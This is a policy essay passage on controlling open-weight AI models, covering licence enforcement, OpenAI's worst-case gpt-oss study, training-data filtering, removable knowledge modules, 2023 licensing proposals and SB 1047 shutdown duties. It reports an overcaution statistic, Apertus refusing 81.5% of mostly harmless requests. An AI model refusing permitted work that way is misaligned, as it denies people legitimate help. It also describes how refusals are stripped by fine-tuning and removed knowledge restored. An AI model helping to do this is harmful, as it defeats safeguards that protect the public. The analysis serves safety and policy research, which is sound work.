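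Even these remedies may not be available. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably hold no copyright in their weights, because US copyright requires a human author and an automatic training process sets the weights. Courts have not settled the point. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the developer has to rely on contract alone, which is also unreliable. Federal copyright law can override contract terms that restrict copying, and often the developer and the user will never have made a valid contract. They conclude that many responsible-AI restrictions on open-weight models are "probably unenforceable".

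Chae and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at how developers publish their terms. An ordinary open-source licence only grants permissions, so nobody has to agree to it, but a use policy imposes duties and therefore needs the user's consent or something the law treats as equivalent. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Apache 2.0 also grants broad, unconditional rights, so any extra restriction attached to a model under that licence conflicts with it. The developer usually has no practical way to discover a breach.

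Chae and colleagues want licences written specifically for open weights, with a standard use policy inside them, while Henderson and Lemley think that legislators, not companies, should decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. Better licences would solve the problems of consent and conflicting terms, but developers still could not see what users are doing. A statute would let public authorities act without waiting for a company to sue, although they too would have to find the user first. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) takes a middle position, treating RAILs as a useful statement of what a developer expects but not as a replacement for wider accountability and oversight.

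### Llama and the Chinese military

In 2024, researchers linked to China's military reported that they had built a research prototype on Llama, despite Meta's ban on military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as evidence that licence terms are hard to enforce, though it describes the military use only as alleged. The prototype does not show that the military put such a system into service.

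If Meta had sued the researchers, it would have been spared the hardest step, identifying them, because they had published their work. A military laboratory that kept quiet would have been much harder to catch. Meta would still have had to show that the researchers had accepted its terms, and a person who gets the weights from a colleague may not have accepted any. It would also have needed a court with power over people working for the Chinese state, and an American judgment would be very hard to collect in China. To claim damages, Meta would have had to put a price on the misuse of a free product. Winning on all of these points would have ended the researchers' licence, but they would still have had a copy of the model.

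The FAA couldn't give direct orders to Chinese airlines either, but China's own aviation regulator could ground them. After downloading the model, the researchers needed nothing that Meta controls, and Meta has no counterpart in Beijing with a reason to help it.

The ban may have had some effect elsewhere. It lets Meta say that it never permitted the use, and it gave defence contractors in countries friendly to the United States a reason to avoid Llama, because their lawyers read licences and they can be sued. If those contractors did avoid Llama, the ban restrained the military users that Washington had least reason to worry about.

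### What a gated download records

Developers can deal with the problem of consent by requiring people to accept terms before they download the files. Anyone downloading the Apertus models from Hugging Face, for example, must first agree to an acceptable-use policy (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). This step records the agreement and gives the project, which is led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, a way to send updates to the organisations that deploy the models.

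Requiring users to click to accept the terms is better than putting a link at the bottom of a page, because a user who has clicked cannot easily claim ignorance of them. The contact list is a modest version of the one the FAA used to tell other authorities about the 737 MAX. But Apertus users can ignore an update they receive, whereas airlines must comply with an airworthiness directive.

The gate also works only once, at download. It cannot record what a user does with the model afterwards, how the user modifies it or who receives a copy. Apertus is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets users pass copies to people who have not gone through the gate. On Chae and colleagues' reading of that licence, it is doubtful whether the policy binds even the users who have. Xu and colleagues say they make no claim about whether their arrangements are legally sufficient.

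The next holder does not need a data centre either, so the operator a regulator would have to find may be one person with a well-equipped computer. One of the outside groups that tested Apertus before its release showed that a compressed version of the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, fits on a single 96-gigabyte graphics processor.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Safeguards built into the weights work without contracts or courts. The most common is training the model to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards, so testing the published version reveals little about the versions people may end up running.

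In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the danger that would remain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two planned open-weight models, they made versions that almost never refused and trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks. They then compared these versions with models that people could already use, and asked how much a skilled attacker could add to the model's capabilities after release.

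The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The comparison models were the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

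In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored below it on the other internal tests. It did well on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

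The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity, where o3 was the only comparison model. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a chain of steps, gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero unless given hints. Most failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

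OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the model.

The study reports several weaknesses. The training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The team also did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the results understate what an attacker could do with them. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the study's conclusion about added risk somewhat more secure.

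Comparing a release with existing models has a more basic problem. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little to the previous one, and after ten such releases the public may have something that nobody would have agreed to publish in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. By that measure, gpt-oss's margin of safety was not large. A month before its release, OpenAI had launched a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, that it treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

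### Certifying a model that nobody can call back

The FAA can approve an aircraft design without considering everything a future owner might do to the aircraft, because owners need further approval for major changes and the agency can order corrections later. The 737 MAX passed certification with a fatal defect, and regulators could address it only because they still had authority over every aircraft.

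With published weights, there is no second stage. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the checks before release matter much more because the decision can't be reversed. Testers have to judge both the published model and the worst model that someone else could make from it. OpenAI's study attempted this, and it is the closest AI equivalent to certifying an aircraft that can never be brought back for repairs.

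OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss still falls far short of FAA certification. OpenAI had no agreed minimum standard for open-weight models, so it compared gpt-oss with competing models. It also ran most of the tests and made the release decision itself, whereas Boeing cannot issue its own type certificate. The tests also provide a weaker kind of evidence. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

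The result also becomes outdated, because attackers' methods and equipment improve while the weights stay the same. Eleven months after gpt-oss and o3 failed in OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, Kimi K3 once completed a whole attack on a simulated company network. The test was different and Kimi K3 is a much larger model, but a developer in 2025 could not assume that open-weight models would remain poor at such attacks.

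One answer is to leave a wider safety margin by setting stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, where monitoring and restricted access can reduce some of the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, and one of the two organisations behind it is Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that testing should decide whether an open model is too risky, and that such testing would have to be global and include China. Anthropic competes with open-weight models, but his point about global testing is still sound, because a dangerous model published in a country without tests is available everywhere else.

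### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. An attacker who removed the refusals would get much less from a model that had never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI made a mild attempt to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering its training data for hazardous biological content and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. The effect was hard to see. After both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

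O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, went much further in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a technical list, which took out 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A gentler version, used for the last stage of training, sent those documents to a small AI classifier that decided which to discard. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so it adds little expense for a developer that is already training a model.

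The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere. The models were also substantially resistant to attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods, meant to suppress knowledge a model has already learned, usually fail within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over the earlier methods they tested.

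They also found a large gap in the protection. A filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge of its own, but it can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the question, for example through a search tool. Other safeguards helped with this, but none of the defences they tested withstood attacks that combined different approaches.

The experiment was also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. As a sensible precaution, the questions cover harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so they don't measure danger directly. Results from models of this size cannot establish whether much larger models could work out the missing material from the biology they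 are allowed to learn.

Little work of this kind is public. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that it costs too much for most academic and non-profit groups, while the large companies that could afford it reveal little about their training data. "Who knows if they do it," she said. A regulator that wanted to rely on filtering would need to see the data, or at least a trustworthy account of it, because it could not tell from the weights alone what a developer had left out.

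### Removable modules

Filtering training data removes material that some users need, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory. A developer could train one model with the virology and another without it, but each further combination of subjects would require another full training run.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Most of them work at the AI company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic. GRAM adds small modules to each of the layers that a language model uses to process text, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology modules always learn from it, but the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects mostly in the virology modules. The developer can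 later delete them, which leaves a model close to one that never trained on the virology papers.

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One GRAM run produced five versions, one with only the general material and four that each added a single subject. They performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, and training those five took five times as much computing as the GRAM run.

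Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text on a subject and compared this with an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The aim is a score near 1 on subjects the developer keeps and near 0 on those it removes.

No method scored close to 0, since anyone who can read English can predict a good part of a virology paper. But when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, much better than the 0.85 for filtering. This matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. A filter misses unlabelled virology papers, and the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, the virology modules seem to attract much of that material once they have begun to specialise.

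The team also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For both filtering and GRAM, removal worked better and the remaining knowledge became harder to restore as the models grew. This is encouraging, but the trend relies on a single training run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result for the subject it kept was an outlier at 5 billion parameters.

The attack in these tests was mild. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, or whether the method works at the scale of leading models. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its production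 models and is not sure it ever will.

Some harmful abilities may not be separable from useful ones. Biology has its own vocabulary and literature, but a model that is good at finding and fixing software bugs already has much of what it needs to attack software. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, so deleting it doesn't show much about whether that kind of skill can be removed. OpenAI's results also suggest an overlap, since gpt-oss failed in the hacking tests mostly because it lacked general competence, which every developer is trying to improve.

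Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users such as vaccine laboratories. If the method did work at full scale, the public model would have no operator to license, but the dangerous part would stay with an operator that a regulator could find and license.

### A lawful company, a careless user and a determined attacker

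Terms of use work best on companies that were already unlikely to cause much trouble. A bank has assets, a reputation and a legal department, so it will probably obey a clause that may be unenforceable rather than pay to test it in court. It also bears much of the burden of clumsy safeguards. On a set of requests that look dangerous but are mostly harmless, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% at an early stage of its training and 81.5% after the stages that taught it to behave well, though some of those refusals were justified. A company that finds this intolerable has a legitimate reason to weaken the safeguards.

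A careless user may never read the terms, if there are any. Built-in refusals help if the user runs the model as published, but they are less reliable after fine-tuning. Even harmless training data can accidentally weaken them, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the damage. Tse and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the user will install a corrected version. Filtering the model's original training data should hold up better, because knowledge that is hard to restore on purpose is unlikely to return by accident when someone fine-tunes the model on, for example, customer-service emails.

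A determined attacker can ignore the terms of use, give a false name to download the model and remove its refusals. Only missing knowledge is a real obstacle, mainly in subjects such as biology, where a developer can identify the material to leave out. A model's size also gives some protection. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and modifying them takes a great deal of computing power and skill. However, those groups are also the most able to restore the missing knowledge.

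## The licensing proposals of 2023 and what they said about open release

Licence terms and built-in safeguards do little against a determined attacker, so the remaining option is for a government to decide which models developers may release. OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft, a group of 24 researchers and two US senators proposed this between May and September 2023. All wanted to license the companies that develop the most capable models, and Microsoft also wanted to license data centres. Only the researchers discussed developers who publish their weights at any length.

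### Altman asks for an agency

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards. The agency also "could take that license away", as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him.

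Under this plan, developers would hold the licences and would need one only for models above a capability threshold. The agency could revoke a licence, as the FAA can revoke a certificate. Altman told the senators that a new law should not hold back smaller companies, researchers and open-source models working at a smaller scale. An open model above the threshold would presumably still have needed a licence. Revoking it would have stopped the developer from distributing the model, but anyone who already had the weights could have kept using them.

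Brookings objected that licensing alone would not provide effective oversight of large language models, especially if it covered only the most capable ones. Congress did not create the agency. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, the hearing was about competition with China, and according to Fortune (2025) he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI. This does not strictly contradict his earlier request, since he could still have considered licensing good regulation, but his emphasis had changed greatly in two years.

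### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Nine days after Altman's first hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's proposal on the company's behalf in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) and added much of the detail about how licensing would work. A developer would need a licence to train or deploy a "highly capable" model. To get the licence, the developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test it, and keep monitoring it after release.

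Smith wanted the threshold to eventually depend on what a model can do. Because nobody yet knew how to write such a rule, he suggested starting with the amount of computing used in training. He expected that measure to become outdated as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. The rule was meant to cover a few frontier models and exempt the rest of the industry.

He also proposed a second licence, for the operators of the data centres that run these models. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and possibly for compliance with export controls. It would also have duties modelled on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The developer would have to know that its cloud provider was licensed. For sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly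 with customers would have to know who they were. Smith also suggested that data centres might report any use of computing large enough to be a major training run.

A regulator would therefore have had two companies to deal with, the one that designed the model and the one that ran it, much as aviation separates Boeing from an airline. In his passages on licensing, Smith explains how a company would get a licence but not how it would lose one, and he doesn't mention open release. But a rule that highly capable models may run only in licensed data centres would in practice prohibit publishing their weights, because a downloaded copy can run anywhere. Smith called moving weights across borders "currently trivial" and noted that many experts thought secrecy essential to their security.

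The plan assumed that a powerful model needs a large data centre, which was true of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It is still roughly true of Kimi K3, but not of the compressed Apertus model. The smaller the machine that can run a dangerous model, the less a regulator gains from licensing data centres.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest. It had built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models, and it sold access to those models through its own cloud. Smith tried to address this concern by proposing that developers be allowed to build and license their own facilities.

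No such licences followed in the United States. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk capabilities, examines more closely any model that shows them, and adds safeguards in proportion to the risk. The testing resembles what Smith wanted in 2023, but Microsoft does it under its own framework, and no licence depends on the results.

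### LLaMA and the letter to Meta

By the time Altman and Smith described future licences, Meta had already lost control of a set of weights. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The weights also appeared on BitTorrent, a network where users copy files directly from one another.

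Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the U.S. Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. The senators accepted that open models let outside researchers find and fix flaws, and that keeping AI inside a few companies could stifle competition. But they thought that developers could update and control hosted models more effectively, and that an open model, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors".

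As an example, the senators noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This is a weak test of danger, because a swindler can write such a note without help. Their stronger complaint was that Meta's published documents showed no meaningful assessment of what would happen if the weights spread beyond the approved researchers, although such a spread was easy to foresee.

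In their letter, the senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to track copies and their uses, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable to publish. They could only request a reply by 15 June, whereas the FAA can demand such answers and ground an aircraft if it finds them unsatisfactory.

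By then, researchers at Stanford University had already built a derivative of LLaMA called Alpaca. They spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model so that it would imitate ChatGPT. They soon took Alpaca offline because of hosting costs and safety concerns, but left the code and instructions for rebuilding it on GitHub. Meta had no part in either decision. The Stanford team could shut down its own service, but it could not withdraw the code and instructions once they were published.

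VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that supporters of open-source AI saw the letter as a warning to every developer. In comments reproduced by the R Street Institute, a think tank, its analyst Adam Thierer called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of the politics of intimidation. He argued that open source is an easy target because officials find it hard to control and companies with closed models would like less competition.

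The senators' inquiries did not deter Meta from open release. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described the company as more committed to it, and Meta released Llama 2 in July.

### Publication as a form of deployment

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the fullest answer of that year to the problem of open weights. Its authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models that only might have such abilities, because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. As a first guide, the paper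 suggested looking at models trained with a very large amount of computing, perhaps more than any earlier model, and mentioned an estimate of 10²⁶ operations.

Under the licensing scheme that Anderljung and colleagues described, a developer would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They listed air travel among the industries that already require such licences. They also used aviation as a precedent for licensing development, since the United States requires a special certificate even for a test flight of an experimental aircraft. A development licence could require protection against theft, because a model can be stolen before its release. The deployment licence would last only as long as the developer met the safety standards, and the regulator could revoke it.

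"Frontier AI Regulation" counted publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it widely, alongside offering it through a chatbot or to other companies' software. An open release would therefore need the same licence as a hosted one, but the licence would be much harder to get. The paper recommended that developers keep the "legal and technical ability to quickly roll back deployed models on short notice", for example by holding back the weights until publication appears sufficiently safe. A developer loses that ability once the weights are published.

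Their scheme for matching deployment to risk leads to the same result. It has four levels:

| Assessed risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later improvements | Deploy without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Deploy, keep the weights from high-risk parties, and monitor for perhaps 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Deploy with customer checks, limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring |
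| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Do not deploy, and consider deleting the model |

The restrictions at the second and third levels depend on controlling who has the weights or on watching how people use the model. A developer that publishes weights gives up both, so only a model at the first level could safely be open. Even then, assessors would have to be confident about improvements nobody has invented yet. Anderljung and colleagues describe several that appeared after models were already in use, such as telling a language model to reason step by step, which makes it better at solving problems. They wanted developers to repeat a light version of the risk assessment about every three months. If an open-weight model got a bad result, the developer could no longer restrict the copies people already had.

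They considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities and thought that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that regulation could entrench large companies and that an agency without enough expertise might come under the influence of the industry it regulates.

Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, called more bluntly for the same limit on open release. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as wanting a licensing regime under which the government could say that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

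The United States did not adopt the licence. Parts of the testing programme survived as voluntary practice. For example, OpenAI tried to build the most harmful version of gpt-oss it could before releasing the model. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 reused the figure of 10²⁶ operations.

### The senators' framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their own plan on 8 September 2023, three months after their letter to Meta. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, is short and has one paragraph on licensing. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. A licence would require programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could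 audit companies seeking licences, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

The outline mentions neither open release nor revocation. The first omission is surprising, since the same two senators had just complained that nobody could withdraw LLaMA. A separate paragraph asks Congress to limit the transfer of advanced AI models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Publishing weights makes them available in all of those countries, so a strict law on transfers would conflict with open release, but the framework does not mention this. It also calls for companies to be liable, to regulators and to private plaintiffs, when their models cause certain harms. It does not explain who would be liable if someone else had altered the model first.

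Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). A year after the announcement, AGORA still listed the framework as proposed, not enacted.

### Who would be answerable for a published model

| Proposal | Who needs a licence | Trigger | Revocation | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
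| Altman, May | Developer | "A certain scale of capabilities" | Yes | Smaller open projects should be free to continue |
| Smith, May | Developer and data-centre operator | High capability, measured at first by training compute | Not described | Not mentioned in the licensing plan, but hard to reconcile with licensed data centres |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Developer, for wide deployment and perhaps for development | Possible severe danger, with 10²⁶ operations as a rough guide | Yes | Counts as deployment, and should wait until it appears safe |
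| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Developer | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A threshold like Altman's exempts most open models and leaves nobody answerable to the agency for them. This is reasonable if models below the threshold are harmless. But a threshold based on training compute can miss dangerous derivatives, because somebody can fine-tune a published model for a few hundred dollars without coming near the limit. A threshold based on capability would cover a dangerous derivative in principle, but the agency would still have to find out that it existed and who had made it.

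If publication counts as deployment, the developer is answerable on the day of release. The regulator can refuse permission, and this is the only power of that kind in these plans that works on an open-weight model before copies spread. After release, the developer still holds a licence, but the people running the copies don't. The FAA would be in the same position if it could cancel Boeing's type certificate but had no authority over airlines.

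The senators left the matter open, which would have passed the decision to the new oversight body or the courts. Developers would have had to guess whether they could publish a model once it was registered and had passed its tests.

All four plans were also American, and a US licence could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. Smith wanted licensing to provide a basis for cooperation between countries with shared safety goals. But China and the United States probably would not have agreed on whether to license Kimi K3, since the White House accused its developer, Moonshot, of theft in 2026.

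### Would licensing work, and whom would it favour?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor rejected licensing on 10 June 2023, four days after the letter to Meta. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued against the idea that a government could contain harmful models by allowing only licensed organisations to build the most advanced ones, much as it tries to contain nuclear weapons. They thought such a rule would be unenforceable, would benefit established companies, and would make AI less safe by concentrating its development among them.

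The objections that licensing would stifle competition and that nobody could enforce it can both be true if the rule affects people differently. A start-up with investors and an office would obey it or close, while an anonymous group sharing weights online would ignore it. A licence would still reduce the number of people using a dangerous model, since most organisations follow the law, but a larger share of the remaining users would be people willing to break it.

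The objection that the plans were unenforceable is also stronger against some parts than others. In 2023, training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars and needed specialised hardware, so a regulator had a fair chance of finding whoever did it. Running a finished model was far cheaper. Licensing training is feasible for as long as it stays expensive and visible, but regulators may still be unable to control copies of a finished model.

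Anderljung and colleagues thanked Jeremy Howard, a researcher and advocate of open-source AI, for comments on their paper. In July 2023 he published a long reply arguing that if AI became as powerful as supporters of licensing feared, licensing would give the few organisations allowed to have the full models enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let people build and study models freely, so that society could defend itself with the same tools.

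Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, took the worry about power seriously but doubted that open weights would do much to reduce it. They separated several things people mean by democratising AI. Publishing weights helps more people develop AI, because outside programmers can examine and adapt a model. It also helps more people use AI, though most of them need easy-to-use software as well.

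Publishing a model's weights does less to spread profits. Few groups outside the large companies can afford to train an advanced model, and a company that publishes one can use volunteers' improvements in its own products. Publication does least to spread control over decisions about AI, because the company still chooses what to train and whether and when to release it, without a public vote. Seger and colleagues suggested other ways to share power, such as citizens' assemblies, oversight boards chosen by the public, and regulation by elected governments.

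Their analysis works best against the broad claim that open source makes AI democratic. It is less convincing against Howard's fear of what happens when a few organisations hold a capability that nobody else has. An open-weight model limits that advantage even if its users had no say in its design. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also gives the fear some support, since one unpublished letter was enough to take Fable 5 away from customers around the world.

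### Marginal risk and irreversible release

Another objection, made by Kapoor and many co-authors in 2024, was that policy on open models should depend on marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. If a search engine already provides dangerous instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk, and restricting it would burden researchers and small companies for almost no gain in safety. They found that research at the time was not good enough to measure the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

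Supporters of licensing had already accepted part of the critics' marginal-risk argument. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a regulator should consider a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without the model. But while the evidence was poor, they would have required tests on the assumption that the next generation of models might be dangerous, whereas the critics put more of the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions.

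Seger and colleagues made the fullest case for waiting. They agreed that publishing AI models had brought large net benefits so far and did not claim that any existing model was too risky to release. But they expected this to change for some highly capable models, because release is irreversible and the usual security advantage of open software may not carry over. With ordinary software, many people can inspect the code, and flaws are often straightforward to fix. Flaws in a model take longer to understand, fixes are less reliable, and nobody can make users install them, including malicious users who benefit from the flaws.

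They advised looking for other ways to get the benefits of open release when a model poses significant threats. A developer can release the model in stages to wider groups, or give researchers and auditors special access on its own servers. It can also publish the weights later, once defences have improved. Before any open release, testers should try removing the safeguards and fine-tuning the model for misuse. They cited the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose first version had a safety filter that users easily disabled. Its developer, Stability AI, later removed inappropriate images from the training data, an early use of the method that O'Brien and colleagues developed for text.

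The two sides differ most over which mistake is worse. A government that restricts a harmless model loses some research and competition but can later lift the restriction, whereas it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. That asymmetry favours caution, but only if the danger is plausible, because otherwise it would justify holding back every new model indefinitely. Marginal risk is a sensible check on that, although OpenAI's researchers warned in their gpt-oss study that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

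### Monitoring instead of restriction

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them. It judged that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It credited open weights with widening access to AI for researchers and smaller companies. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with warning signs set in advance, and be ready to act if those signs appeared, including by limiting access to the weights.

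This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, and it left room to change course. But a regulator that discovers a danger after the weights are published can restrict only the next open-weight model, so the monitoring has to finish before release.

The government's test results for Kimi K3 came out four days before the weights, but officials had no authority over its developer. NTIA's advice would have helped more with an American developer, which the government could have ordered to wait.

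### What an approval system needs

Many of the people who proposed licences had in mind the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined how well that model would transfer. They define approval regulation as a system in which a product must undergo a minimum amount of experimentation and the government's licence depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple application of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

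One reason is that the product is hard to define. A medicine has a fixed formula and an airliner has an approved design, so everyone knows what the regulator has approved. Approval of an AI model might cover only the weights, or also the filters and tools around them. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters, add tools and change the weights. None of the 2023 plans explained how a regulator could make an unknown person with a downloaded model seek approval for major changes, as aircraft owners must.

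Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty about the harms, a term named after the economist Frank Knight for cases in which nobody can put reliable probabilities on what might happen. A drug trial can count heart attacks among patients who did and didn't take the medicine, but testers of a general-purpose model have to guess which harms to look for, and they can't run a controlled trial of a rare catastrophe.

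Finally, Carpenter and Ezell say the risks may be transmissible. A dangerous drug mainly injures the people who take it, and a regulator can limit the damage by stopping sales and warning doctors. A model's victims may be people who have never used it, such as the customers of a hospital or bank that someone attacks with its help. Stopping downloads would not protect them from the copies already in use.

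## Duties to shut down or withdraw a model in SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

A law for stopping a dangerous AI model has to specify which copies must stop and who must stop them. Legislators in California and the European Union had to answer these questions while developers were publishing weights for anyone to download. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down. State legislators rewrote that duty several times in 2024 and passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the Union's executive, seek the withdrawal or recall of a model.

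### A shutdown of every copy

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", which the version of 16 April defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough computing to perform about as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The bill required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model.

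The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". A person could be any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Derivative models included exact copies, modified copies and combinations of the model with other software.

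Taken literally, this required a developer to be able to stop its model on a stranger's computer. The developer of a hosted model comes close to having this ability, because nobody else has the weights. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have it and can't easily build it. If the developer hid an off switch in the program that runs the weights, users could run them with a different program.

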